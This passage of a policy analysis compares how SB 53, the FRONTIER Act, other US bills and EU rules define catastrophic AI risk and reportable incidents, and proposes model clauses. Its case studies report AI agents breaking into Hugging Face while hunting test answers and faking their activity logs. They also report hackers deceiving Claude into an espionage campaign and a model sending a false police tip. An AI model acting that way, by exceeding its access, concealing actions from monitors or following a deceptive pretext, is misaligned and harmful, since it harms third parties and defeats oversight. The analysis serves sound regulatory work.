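| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | The legislature |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10^26 operations | For a "large" developer, over three years: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | The under secretary can only raise the figures |
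| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year | No such power reported |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | At least 10^25 operations | None reported | A secretary adjusts the model test yearly |
| Anthropic's June framework | "Very large models" | Revenue from AI above $500 million a year, or AI research spending above $1 billion | No such power reported |

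The July text published by the US House of Representatives requires large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year. The bill's licensed verifiers assess only a higher tier of "very large" developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one sponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

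The 10^26 figure already misses important models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. These included some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts operations as the statutes do, those models are not "frontier models" under SB 53 and would not be under the July bill.

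The July bill would still cover Anthropic if the company had ever trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. But the framework the bill requires need only cover frontier models, and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes only harms from those models. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations helped a terrorist kill 60 people, the harm would fall outside the definition, regardless of the company's size.

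Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high, so regulators can't rely on outside estimates to enforce the threshold. They would need the developer's records and a detailed counting rule. The July bill includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, but doesn't mention the compute a developer uses on a large model to train a smaller one on its outputs. A developer could leave that compute out and stay under the threshold.

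The bill's update power would make the gap worse. The under secretary would have to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the others, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the computing threshold, yet the under secretary may only raise it. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations now would need about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below even the European threshold.

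Letting an official raise thresholds but not lower them assures small companies and universities that they can't be brought under the law without a vote in Congress. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) calls the rulemaking authority "narrow" in its *Section-by-Section Summary*. A better compromise would let the official lower the computing threshold but would keep the revenue and spending tests, which already protect small developers from the heavier duties.

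The text also has a drafting error that could lead to a legal challenge. The update power refers to "subsection (l)" of the definitions, but the definitions are numbered paragraphs. A court would probably conclude that Congress meant paragraph 12, which defines a frontier model, because l is the twelfth letter of the alphabet. It would be easier to correct the reference than to leave the question to a court.

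If a law sets its threshold in dollars, the amount of computing needed to reach it changes with prices, even if nobody amends the law. If $100 million buys 10^26 operations and cloud prices then halve, the same money buys 2 × 10^26, so the AI Kill Switch Act would cover fewer models. The Act's revenue test, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, requires an operator to have earned $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, that could exclude a new system in its first year, when people know least about it.

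### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these difficulties by regulating the company. They suggest a trigger such as a firm's yearly spending on AI research and development. A developer that trains a model more cheaply would usually still be covered, because it would spend the savings on more research. Kaplan's post also supports this argument, since it describes computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research even though individual models need less of it.

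Some dangers also arise from how a company works. A developer that lets AI agents write its code with little supervision, or stores its model weights insecurely, creates a risk that examining a single released model would not reveal. A company-based law can set rules for these practices across the whole business.

The strongest objection to Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is that a small company could build a dangerous model. A startup might spend $50 million training a model on a larger rival's outputs and come close to the rival's abilities. The law wouldn't cover the startup until it grew, and by then it might have published the weights. A drafter can also cover any model that performs as well on specified tests as the largest companies' models did a year earlier. Those tests would be easier to apply to hacking than to biology or loss of control.

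The choice of "and" or "or" to join a statute's company tests can also decide who is covered. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research but sells nothing would not be a "large" developer under the July FRONTIER Act, because it has no revenue. Anthropic's framework would cover it if it trained very large models, because high spending is enough. "Or" is the better choice for a law about catastrophic risk, since an unreleased model can escape or be stolen before it earns any money.

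Company-based laws still need careful definitions. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval to operate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't define "AI company". The term could cover a bank that builds its own fraud detector, a chipmaker and a chatbot developer.

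### What the definition triggers in the new federal bills

Three proposals from the last weeks of 2026 would attach heavier consequences to a finding of danger than SB 53 does: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. According to Targeted News Service, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff's office announced the MONITOR Act the next day. The comparison below follows Hashim and colleagues.

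| Proposal | Who evaluates models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release, and issue emergency halting orders |

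The coverage threshold would matter more under the MONITOR Act than under the other two. An advanced model would need approval whether or not anyone had found a danger, so a developer would first have to work out whether its model counts as advanced. The definition of risk would matter later, when the regulator decided on the application. A doubtful model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it, whereas under a power to block it would stay on the market until the regulator acted. The same loose definition would therefore delay safe models under an approval requirement and let dangerous ones through under a power to block.

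Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act draft would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt models, while most of its other measures would take 18 months. The secretary might therefore have to decide whether to halt a model before the detailed safety standards existed, so the statute's own definition of danger would have to be clear enough to use without them.

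*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill's emergency power as one to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That is a sensible summary for the public, but "immediate" would be risky in a statute. Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a model that could help make a pathogen. An attack might be a year away, so the danger isn't immediate in the ordinary sense, but the last chance to prevent it is before publication. An emergency power should apply when either the harm or the last practical chance to stop it is close.

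The July FRONTIER Act made the opposite mistake. It defined "imminent catastrophic risk", its trigger for emergency orders, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". But under the bill a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, which can be present today even if the disaster is ten years away. Read literally, "imminent" added almost nothing, so the emergency power covered every catastrophic risk that already existed. A developer would surely argue for a narrower reading. Congress could settle the matter by requiring the harm, rather than the risk, to be imminent.

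California may face the same choice. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes the governor's recommendations to let the state order a model's shutdown in an emergency and limit the computing power a company devotes to AI-run AI research. When the legislature returns on December 7, it could reuse SB 53's definition for the shutdown power. But that definition was written for disclosure, and it would not cover, for example, a gang that used an obedient model to attack hospitals. Wiblin considers a court challenge a bigger threat to the plan than Congress, which is another reason to define precisely when the state can order a shutdown.

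### Graded levels instead of one line

All these definitions have a single threshold, above which every duty applies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes graded hazard levels instead. Companies already grade their own models. Google DeepMind (2025) refined the critical levels in its safety framework to identify the threats that need its strictest controls. In April 2026 it added a second kind of level, "tracked capability levels", in some domains.

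A statute could do something similar with harm. For example, a risk of more than 10 deaths or $200 million in damage could require a written assessment. A risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion could require an outside audit and stronger security. A risk of more than 1,000 deaths or $20 billion could require approval before release. A developer would then have a reason to reduce a very large risk even if it could not get the potential damage below $1 billion.

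Grading also makes mistakes less serious. If an evaluator wrongly puts a $900 million risk just above the $1 billion threshold, the developer has to hire an auditor but doesn't lose its product. But companies and regulators can dispute each of the three thresholds, and the evidence may be too weak to separate neighbouring levels. Estimates of the harm from a cyberattack, for example, can easily differ by a factor of ten. The levels should therefore be far apart, and two or three are probably enough.

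### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration, not the text of any bill. It combines a list, a general test and a limited power to update.

1. "Material risk" means a foreseeable risk, likely enough to affect a careful developer's decisions, that one or more covered models will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, more than 500 serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage and lost income.
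2. The harm may come from one incident, or from a series of incidents within 12 months that share an attacker, a method of misuse or a flaw in a model.
3. The harm must arise because a model:
   - gives help that ordinary sources do not offer in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, or in carrying out a cyberattack;
   - acts without effective human oversight in a way that causes death, serious injury, or the loss or destruction of property;
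   - evades the control of its developer or user; or
   - acts in a way that the agency has added under paragraph 5.
4. Before a developer publishes a covered model's weights, or takes any other step that it could not reverse within 30 days, it must also assess risks one-fifth as large as those in paragraph 1.
5. The agency may add to paragraph 3 by rule if evidence shows that the added conduct could cause harm as large as that in paragraph 1. It must consider how far and how fast the harm would spread, how cheaply people could repeat it, and how long recovery would take. The rule lapses after two years unless the legislature enacts it.
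6. A covered model is a general-purpose model whose developer spent more than $1 billion on AI development in the past year, or one that performs as well as such developers' best models of a year earlier in tests the agency specifies. The agency may raise or lower the spending figure.

| Criterion | Paragraphs | Reason for the wording, and its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 | Separate numbers for deaths and injuries bring the two closer in value. Lost income brings in long outages, but companies will dispute how much they lost. |
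| Scope | 3, 5 and 6 | The list tells developers where to look, and the agency can add to it but not shorten it. Manipulation that causes no loss of the kinds in paragraph 1 stays outside. |
| Replicability | 2 and 5 | A gang's 1,000 break-ins at $2 million each would count together. Someone would still have to prove that they were connected. |
| Irreversibility | 4 and 5 | A developer that can withdraw a hosted model avoids the extra assessment. The one-fifth figure is a judgement, and some useful open models would need more testing. |

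The two-year limit in paragraph 5 lets the agency act quickly without making permanent law. It is also compatible with the US Constitution. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an agency's decisions by a vote of one chamber, but Congress can let a rule expire or pass an ordinary statute to keep it. If Congress is deadlocked, a useful addition could lapse, so the agency should be free to reissue it on new evidence.

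A real statute would also need exclusions for public information and for the intended effects of lawful government activity. Paragraph 6 would need attention most often, because the agency would have to replace its tests whenever the best models started getting perfect scores.

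## Testing a definition on real incidents

Before enacting a definition, a drafter can apply it to past incidents and see which ones it covers. This takes a few days and exposes problems that are easy to miss when reading the text alone. It helps to write down first how the law should treat each incident, because it is tempting to change that answer after seeing what the draft does. The set should include trivial incidents as well as alarming ones, or the test will show only what the definition wrongly leaves out and not what it wrongly covers. Changing one fact at a time then shows which words decide the result. A drafter should also hold back a few incidents until the wording is settled, since a definition fitted to known incidents may work poorly on new ones.

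Most frontier AI laws need two tests because they contain two definitions. The definition of "catastrophic risk" or "systemic risk" determines which possible future harms a developer must assess. An event that has already happened must be reported by a deadline if it meets the definition of a "critical safety incident" or "serious incident". An event can be strong evidence of a catastrophic risk and still not be reportable.

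### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour don't count.

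Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. New York and Illinois define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The US House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act keeps the same four events but removes the injury requirement for those involving model weights and loss of control. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. Members of the public could also submit reports.

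The EU AI Act, as quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance, defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a listed harm. The harms are death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

The voluntary Code of Practice goes further for the most capable models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* adds any "serious cybersecurity breach", including theft of weights and cyberattacks, regardless of the damage. Signatories have five days to report a breach, two for a disruption of infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines run from when they know or reasonably suspect that their model was involved. They must eventually explain the root cause and describe any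 connected near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. American state laws, by contrast, require little more than a date and a short summary, as Arnold and Llerena point out.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, carried out the most systematic test of this kind in April. They wanted to know when an incident should go to international bodies, so they wrote eight criteria and arranged them in a flowchart:

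1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did the event involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of weights, or loss of the developer's control? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. Did it cause a recognised type of harm, and was the harm severe or catastrophic?
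6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Four of the flowchart's questions roughly correspond to replicability, size, scope and irreversibility, though the one about root causes covers whether incidents have already recurred, not how easily someone could repeat them. The flowchart ends in "escalate", "alert" (share information) or "discard" (no international response).

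Gomez and colleagues ran ten incidents through the flowchart, then varied facts such as the number of countries affected. It classified five of the ten as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". It worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear role for AI. But it discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. If investigators had found that the plotters got weapons help from a model, the same plot would have gone straight to "escalate". A law that requires proof of causation at the first step can therefore exclude its most serious cases before the facts are established. The Code's "reasonable likelihood" wording avoids this.

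The test also exposed a problem with harm that accumulates. At its peak, the image generator in the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, each of which might rate only 2 or 3 on the five-level severity scale. The flowchart escalated the case after grouping the images, but the paper also reports that, by the scale's numerical descriptions, the case never reached level 4, the intended minimum, in any single category. The assessors evidently relied on judgement to reach the result they thought right, and another team might have stopped at "alert".

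Existing laws mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. Developers rarely see the harm that follows when a model gives dangerous help or its weights are stolen, and the people who see the damage don't know about the model. Neither group therefore has enough information to know that a report is due. Public health rules, by contrast, require a country to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox or SARS.

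Gomez and colleagues would act before harm occurs when three conditions are all met: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable without action, and no single party can see both the developing danger and its results. Requiring a high probability makes sense for an order that halts a product, but it is too strict for a report. If thieves have a 5% chance of using stolen weights to cause $40 billion of damage, few people would call that probability high, but the expected harm is $2 billion and a report takes a few days of staff time.

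### The breach of Hugging Face

The comparisons below apply each law as if it had been in force at the time and had covered the model, unless otherwise noted.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face while looking for answers to a hacking test. According to the fuller account in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and obtained credentials for its messaging platform. An unreleased research model did most of this. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, copied private test data into a public dataset. None of it improved the models' scores.

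The damage was small, but an attacker could have done far more harm with the same access by tampering with software that thousands of companies download. The breach reached a company that had no part in the test. It looks repeatable, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. The companies could replace credentials and patch software, but they can't recall data that someone may have copied while it was public.

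A risk of this kind plausibly meets SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because the models evaded control and carried out a cyberattack with nobody directing them. But at a hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

Nobody was hurt, so only the deception clause could apply. Arnold and Llerena worked through its elements in July and found each one uncertain. The models had bypassed restrictions, but public reports didn't reveal whether they had tried to hide it. The case for reporting was stronger because the test measured hacking ability and wasn't designed to elicit deception. It was hardest to show "materially increased catastrophic risk" from an event with no injuries and limited losses.

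In late August, after the official spoke, an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reports. That is much closer to deceiving the developer. OpenAI has also called the incident a "warning shot" showing that capable agents can take dangerous actions no human directed. A court today might well find the clause satisfied. But a reporting duty that becomes clear only after more than five weeks of investigation has failed. As Arnold and Llerena argue, reports are meant to produce the information that the clause requires in advance.

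Without a legal duty, OpenAI could set the terms on which outsiders learned about the breach. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. This is plausible because SB 1047 would have required reports of models acting autonomously without a user's request. But it too applied only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

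The FRONTIER Act would almost certainly make the breach reportable as a loss of control, but it is less clear when the report would have been due. OpenAI connected the attack to its models on July 20, which would put the deadline at July 23. But in late May, more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, an internal team had noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. If that was already a loss of control, a report was due within days, and officials could have asked questions before another company was harmed. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant the earlier activity was. A statute should specify whose knowledge starts the reporting period, because otherwise a company has a reason to keep bad news from its lawyers.

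The breach fits two of the risks named in the EU's Code, cyber offence and loss of control, and it also fits the Code's five-day reporting rule for cyberattacks. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes a Commission official saying that both companies had informed it of their incidents before the public knew. Whether they had to is disputed. The EU's AI Act exempts some research, and TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the reporting duty applies once a model is on the market, while the model mainly responsible was never released. This argument against a duty to report is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol.

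A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. That is a sensible dividing line, and the Commission may soon have to defend it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as this month. Bloomberg's sources suggested the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

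### A spying campaign and a false tip

In the second event, the model did what its users told it to do. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding tool Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the hackers got into a small number of them. They had tricked Claude by telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm.

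The known damage was again limited, though the loss of secrecy is irreversible. The campaign was highly repeatable because the hackers had built a reusable system around Claude. Anthropic warned that less skilled groups could now attempt similar attacks.

Whether the campaign counts under SB 53 depends on whether the hackers provided meaningful oversight. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points per campaign. A regulator could quote Anthropic's description of the attack as "without substantial human intervention". A developer would reply that the hackers were supervising because they chose every target and reviewed the results. The developer probably has the better argument, since SB 53 doesn't require oversight to be well-intentioned.

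The FRONTIER Act could treat a future campaign of this kind as a catastrophic risk if Claude's help counted as developing a cyber weapon and the possible losses were large enough. But the Act wouldn't have required a report of this campaign, because nobody stole weights, and the model deceived nobody and stayed under its users' control. Removing the harm requirement from two triggers makes no difference here, since the campaign fits neither of them.

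By contrast, Gomez and colleagues' flowchart called for escalating the campaign immediately. Their list of immediate triggers doesn't mention cyberattacks, so they presumably counted the hackers' use of Claude as a loss of control by Anthropic. The campaign qualifies if "loss of control" means that the developer lost control, but not if it means that everyone did. The Code avoids this ambiguity by naming cyberattacks. Under the Code, a first report would have been due about halfway through the ten days Anthropic spent mapping the operation.

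The third event is much smaller. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up in spam. Anthropic included the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), which describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

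This is neither a catastrophic risk nor a reportable incident in California, and the result would be the same in two more harmful scenarios. Suppose copies of the model sent 10,000 false tips, and detectives spent half an hour on each. That would waste 5,000 hours. At $100 an hour, the loss would be about $500,000, or 0.05% of the statutory threshold. If police had arrested an innocent person, the harm would be serious and a European regulator might ask whether it infringed fundamental rights, but SB 53 would still not apply.

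The result under the FRONTIER Act is less certain because the bill doesn't define "loss of control". If a company runs a million agent tasks a day and an agent ignores an instruction in 0.1% of them, the company could have 1,000 reportable incidents a day. It might report them all to avoid the bill's daily penalties. Haiku 4.5 is small and may fall below the computing threshold, but larger models make the same mistakes.

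### A discovery and a death

In the fourth case, no harm had occurred yet. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) discussed weaknesses that the two companies had already disclosed to the US government. They said these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop models from helping people develop new attacks.

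The public doesn't know enough to rate these weaknesses. But a practical attack on a widely used encryption method would score high on all four criteria. It could expose banks, hospitals and governments at once. Anyone with a copy could use it against every system that relied on the method. Replacing the method would take years, and attackers could decrypt messages they had recorded long before.

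None of the three regimes treats such a discovery as an incident, because there has been no breach, injury, theft or deception. SB 53 would count it as revealing a catastrophic risk only if a model might carry out the attack unsupervised or while evading control. The FRONTIER Act would probably also count a model that helped a person carry it out, provided the method was a "cyber weapon". The Code requires developers to assess cyber offence in every case.

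Both American texts require quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, but these are slower, since a discovery made the day after one summary could fail to reach officials until the next. The federal government evidently didn't regard the matter as routine, because the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026).

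The fifth case is the hardest to classify as catastrophic, although its known outcome is the most serious. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in a Florida federal court in October 2024, a mother alleged that a chatbot on Character.AI, a companion service, contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

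A death is irreversible, and a product used by many teenagers can repeat the same pattern with others. But SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would not apply, for three independent reasons. The company's model was almost certainly below the computing threshold. Encouraging suicide can be a crime in some states, but it isn't among the crimes either text lists. One death is also far below the number required, and if 51 families brought the same claim, a court would probably treat the deaths as 51 separate incidents, none of which would meet that number.

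The European definition could cover a single death, even if a model contributed to it indirectly. The Code would then give the model's provider ten days to report it. That duty applies only to the most capable models, so a death could be reportable if the chatbot ran on a leading company's model but not if the same conversation took place on a smaller one, even though the harm would be the same.

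### Which results are faults

The table gives the likely results. "Risk" means the event points to a catastrophic or systemic risk, and "report" means the event would itself be a reportable incident.

| Event | Rates high on | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Scope, replicability, potential size | Risk: plausibly. Report: no, according to the state, though arguable | Risk: yes. Report: yes, as loss of control | Risk: yes. Report: yes, unless the research exemption applies |
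| Spying campaign using Claude | Scope, replicability | Neither, probably | Risk: possibly. Report: no | Risk: yes. Report: yes |
| False police tip | None | Neither | Neither, unless "loss of control" includes minor disobedience | Neither |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Potentially all four | Risk: only if a model could attack unsupervised or evade control. Report: no | Risk: probably. Report: no | Risk: yes. Report: no |
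| Character.AI death | Irreversibility, replicability | Neither | Neither | Risk: no. Report: only for a highly capable model |

The harm an event has caused is a poor guide to the danger it reveals. The Hugging Face breach and the cryptographic findings injured nobody, but they are better evidence of possible catastrophes than the Character.AI case, in which a child died. A law that applies only after large-scale harm will therefore miss the best early evidence of catastrophic risk. It will also offer nothing to the child's family, because a single death does not meet its threshold.

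California's Office of Emergency Services has defended the exclusion of the Hugging Face breach, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a good reason to leave out an ordinary phishing attack on a developer's payroll department, but a poor one to leave out a developer's own models breaking into another company, which is one of the dangers the statute names. OpenAI itself has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Excluding the breach is a fault, and the spying campaign reveals a similar one in both American texts. Police and intelligence agencies can pursue the hackers, but the office that oversees AI developers also needs to know what their models can now do.

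The definition is right to leave out the false police tip. If every such event had to be reported within 72 hours, reports about spam would delay officials in getting to more serious incidents. A pattern of small failures still deserves attention, because an agent that sends an unwanted form today may share a flaw with one that does real damage later. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies report less urgent events periodically, in anonymised and combined form, which would suit the police tip well.

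The laws also rightly don't count the cryptographic findings as an incident, because extending the term to discoveries would make it useless. But they lack a separate requirement that companies promptly and confidentially tell the government about a discovery that could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI did this voluntarily, but a less careful company might not.

The American texts exclude the Character.AI death by design, and adding it to a definition of catastrophe would bring in every fatal accident involving a chatbot. Whether other laws should cover it is a separate question. For reporting, Gomez and colleagues offer a better tool than a count of deaths. A regulator could set a baseline rate of harm and require a report when the rate rises abnormally. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of psychosis, mania or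 suicidal thoughts, so a rule triggered by any such harm would be triggered permanently. If the share grew from 0.07% to 0.10%, more than 200,000 additional people would be affected. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, because they now use different categories.

### A trigger that works before harm

The model clause in the previous section defines a risk, so it would require developers to assess dangers like those behind the breach, the spying campaign and the cryptographic findings, but it doesn't require anyone to report them. A companion clause could read as follows.

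1. A developer must notify the agency within 72 hours of having reason to suspect that:
   - someone has taken a covered model's weights or gained access to them without permission;
   - a covered model has got past the access controls of a computer system without the owner's consent;
   - someone has used a covered model in a serious cyberattack, or to get help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that ordinary sources do not offer; or
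   - a covered model has concealed its actions from the developer's monitoring in ordinary use or in a test not designed to elicit concealment.
2. A developer must notify the agency in confidence within seven days if it discovers a capability or technical weakness that could cause harm as large as a material risk.
3. Every three months, a developer must summarise other cases in which a covered model acted outside its instructions and affected someone outside the company.
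4. A developer has reason to suspect something when any employee responsible for testing, security or monitoring does.

The Hugging Face breach and the spying campaign would fall under paragraph 1, the cryptographic findings under paragraph 2, and the police tip under paragraph 3, if the model was covered. The Character.AI death would fall outside the clause, as intended.

Trivial cases are a harder test. If the second trigger said "entered a computer system without the owner's consent", it would include an agent that reads a public web page whose terms of use forbid automated visitors. Referring to access controls excludes that case. "Serious cyberattack" still needs numerical thresholds, since the Code's glossary doesn't define "serious" either. EU rules for financial companies offer a starting point, with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours or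 a loss above €100,000. The spying campaign might not have met any of these, because spies try not to disrupt anything. A drafter who used these thresholds would therefore have to add theft of confidential data from a government or an operator of critical infrastructure.

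## Should regulation stop at these risks?

Debates about whether new laws should also cover harms like the Character.AI death often confuse the claim that severe risks need special rules with the claim that AI's other harms should get no new rules. A legislator can accept either claim and reject the other.

Many campaigners appear to see no conflict between strict rules for severe AI risks and new rules for everyday ones. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter in which 20 organisations and five individuals asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits of advanced models, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. They based these demands on catastrophic risk and called them a minimum. They also wrote that other measures, including more safety rules for children's use of chatbots,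 deserve Congress's attention. The signatories include the Future of Life Institute, which concentrates on extreme risks, as well as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies.

### The case for a narrow class

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies rather than models, is sceptical of most AI regulation but makes exceptions. Stout describes a post in which Ball presented both the case against broad advance regulation and risks that are hard to dismiss, particularly in cyber operations and biosecurity. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball said lawsuits are not enough for such risks, because being able to sue a terrorist who used AI to start a pandemic is little comfort to the victims. He thinks AI companies are responsible for reducing some dangers of this kind that experts have discussed at length.

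Ball is much less worried about a model deciding by itself to harm humanity. He puts the odds "quite low", though not at zero. He argues that an AI that wanted power would do better by creating economic value than by using force, since the most successful conquerors of modern times have been businesses. Acting in the physical world would also take time, because people replace equipment slowly.

His argument is a reasonable reply to stories of a violent overnight takeover, but a weaker reason to leave loss of control out of a statute, because the route to harm described in the statute doesn't require a model with hostile aims. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. An agent that broke into a hospital's systems for an equally trivial reason could kill people.

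A short list of risks also makes better use of scarce experts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government office has 60 evaluators and that one person needs six months to assess one risk in one model. The office can assess 40 models a year if the law covers three risks, but only five if it covers 24. This comparison holds only if the same people would assess every risk, and checking hiring software for racial bias takes different expertise from judging a laboratory protocol. Scarce expertise is therefore a good reason to give the frontier AI office a short list, but it has little bearing on what other agencies should do.

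The argument about regulatory burden also needs care. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions, so the estimate is weak evidence of compliance costs. The number of laws is better evidence that companies face many different rules. However, very few of those laws concern catastrophic risk, so a narrow definition in a frontier AI statute would leave nearly all of them in place unless Congress also overrode them.

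Politicians who disagree about privacy or discrimination may still agree on the need to prevent disasters. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports that Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz each described the aim of legislation as dealing with "catastrophic risks". Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, told Reuters she wanted oversight of "the greatest risks posed by AI models".

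Senators agreed on the subject but not on a bill. In September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported disputes over how far the legislation should go, with Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, raising her concerns in public. That month, President Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign any new AI rules, according to Reuters. A narrow subject removes some disputes, but senators still have to settle who sets the standards, who can block a model and what happens to state law.

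Regulating AI harms other than catastrophe also has support in both parties. A survey cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The result doesn't show which harms respondents had in mind, so it isn't evidence for either a narrow or a broad law.

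The remaining argument is that existing law already deals with ordinary harms. This is often true, since fraud is illegal with or without AI. But in 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which Homeland Security News Wire gives as an example of a rule for one technology. The act added new law on intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, so Congress evidently didn't think existing law was enough. A legislator who relies on existing law should be able to name the statute that applies and explain how a victim would identify who caused the harm and prove it.

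### Could the class be narrower still?

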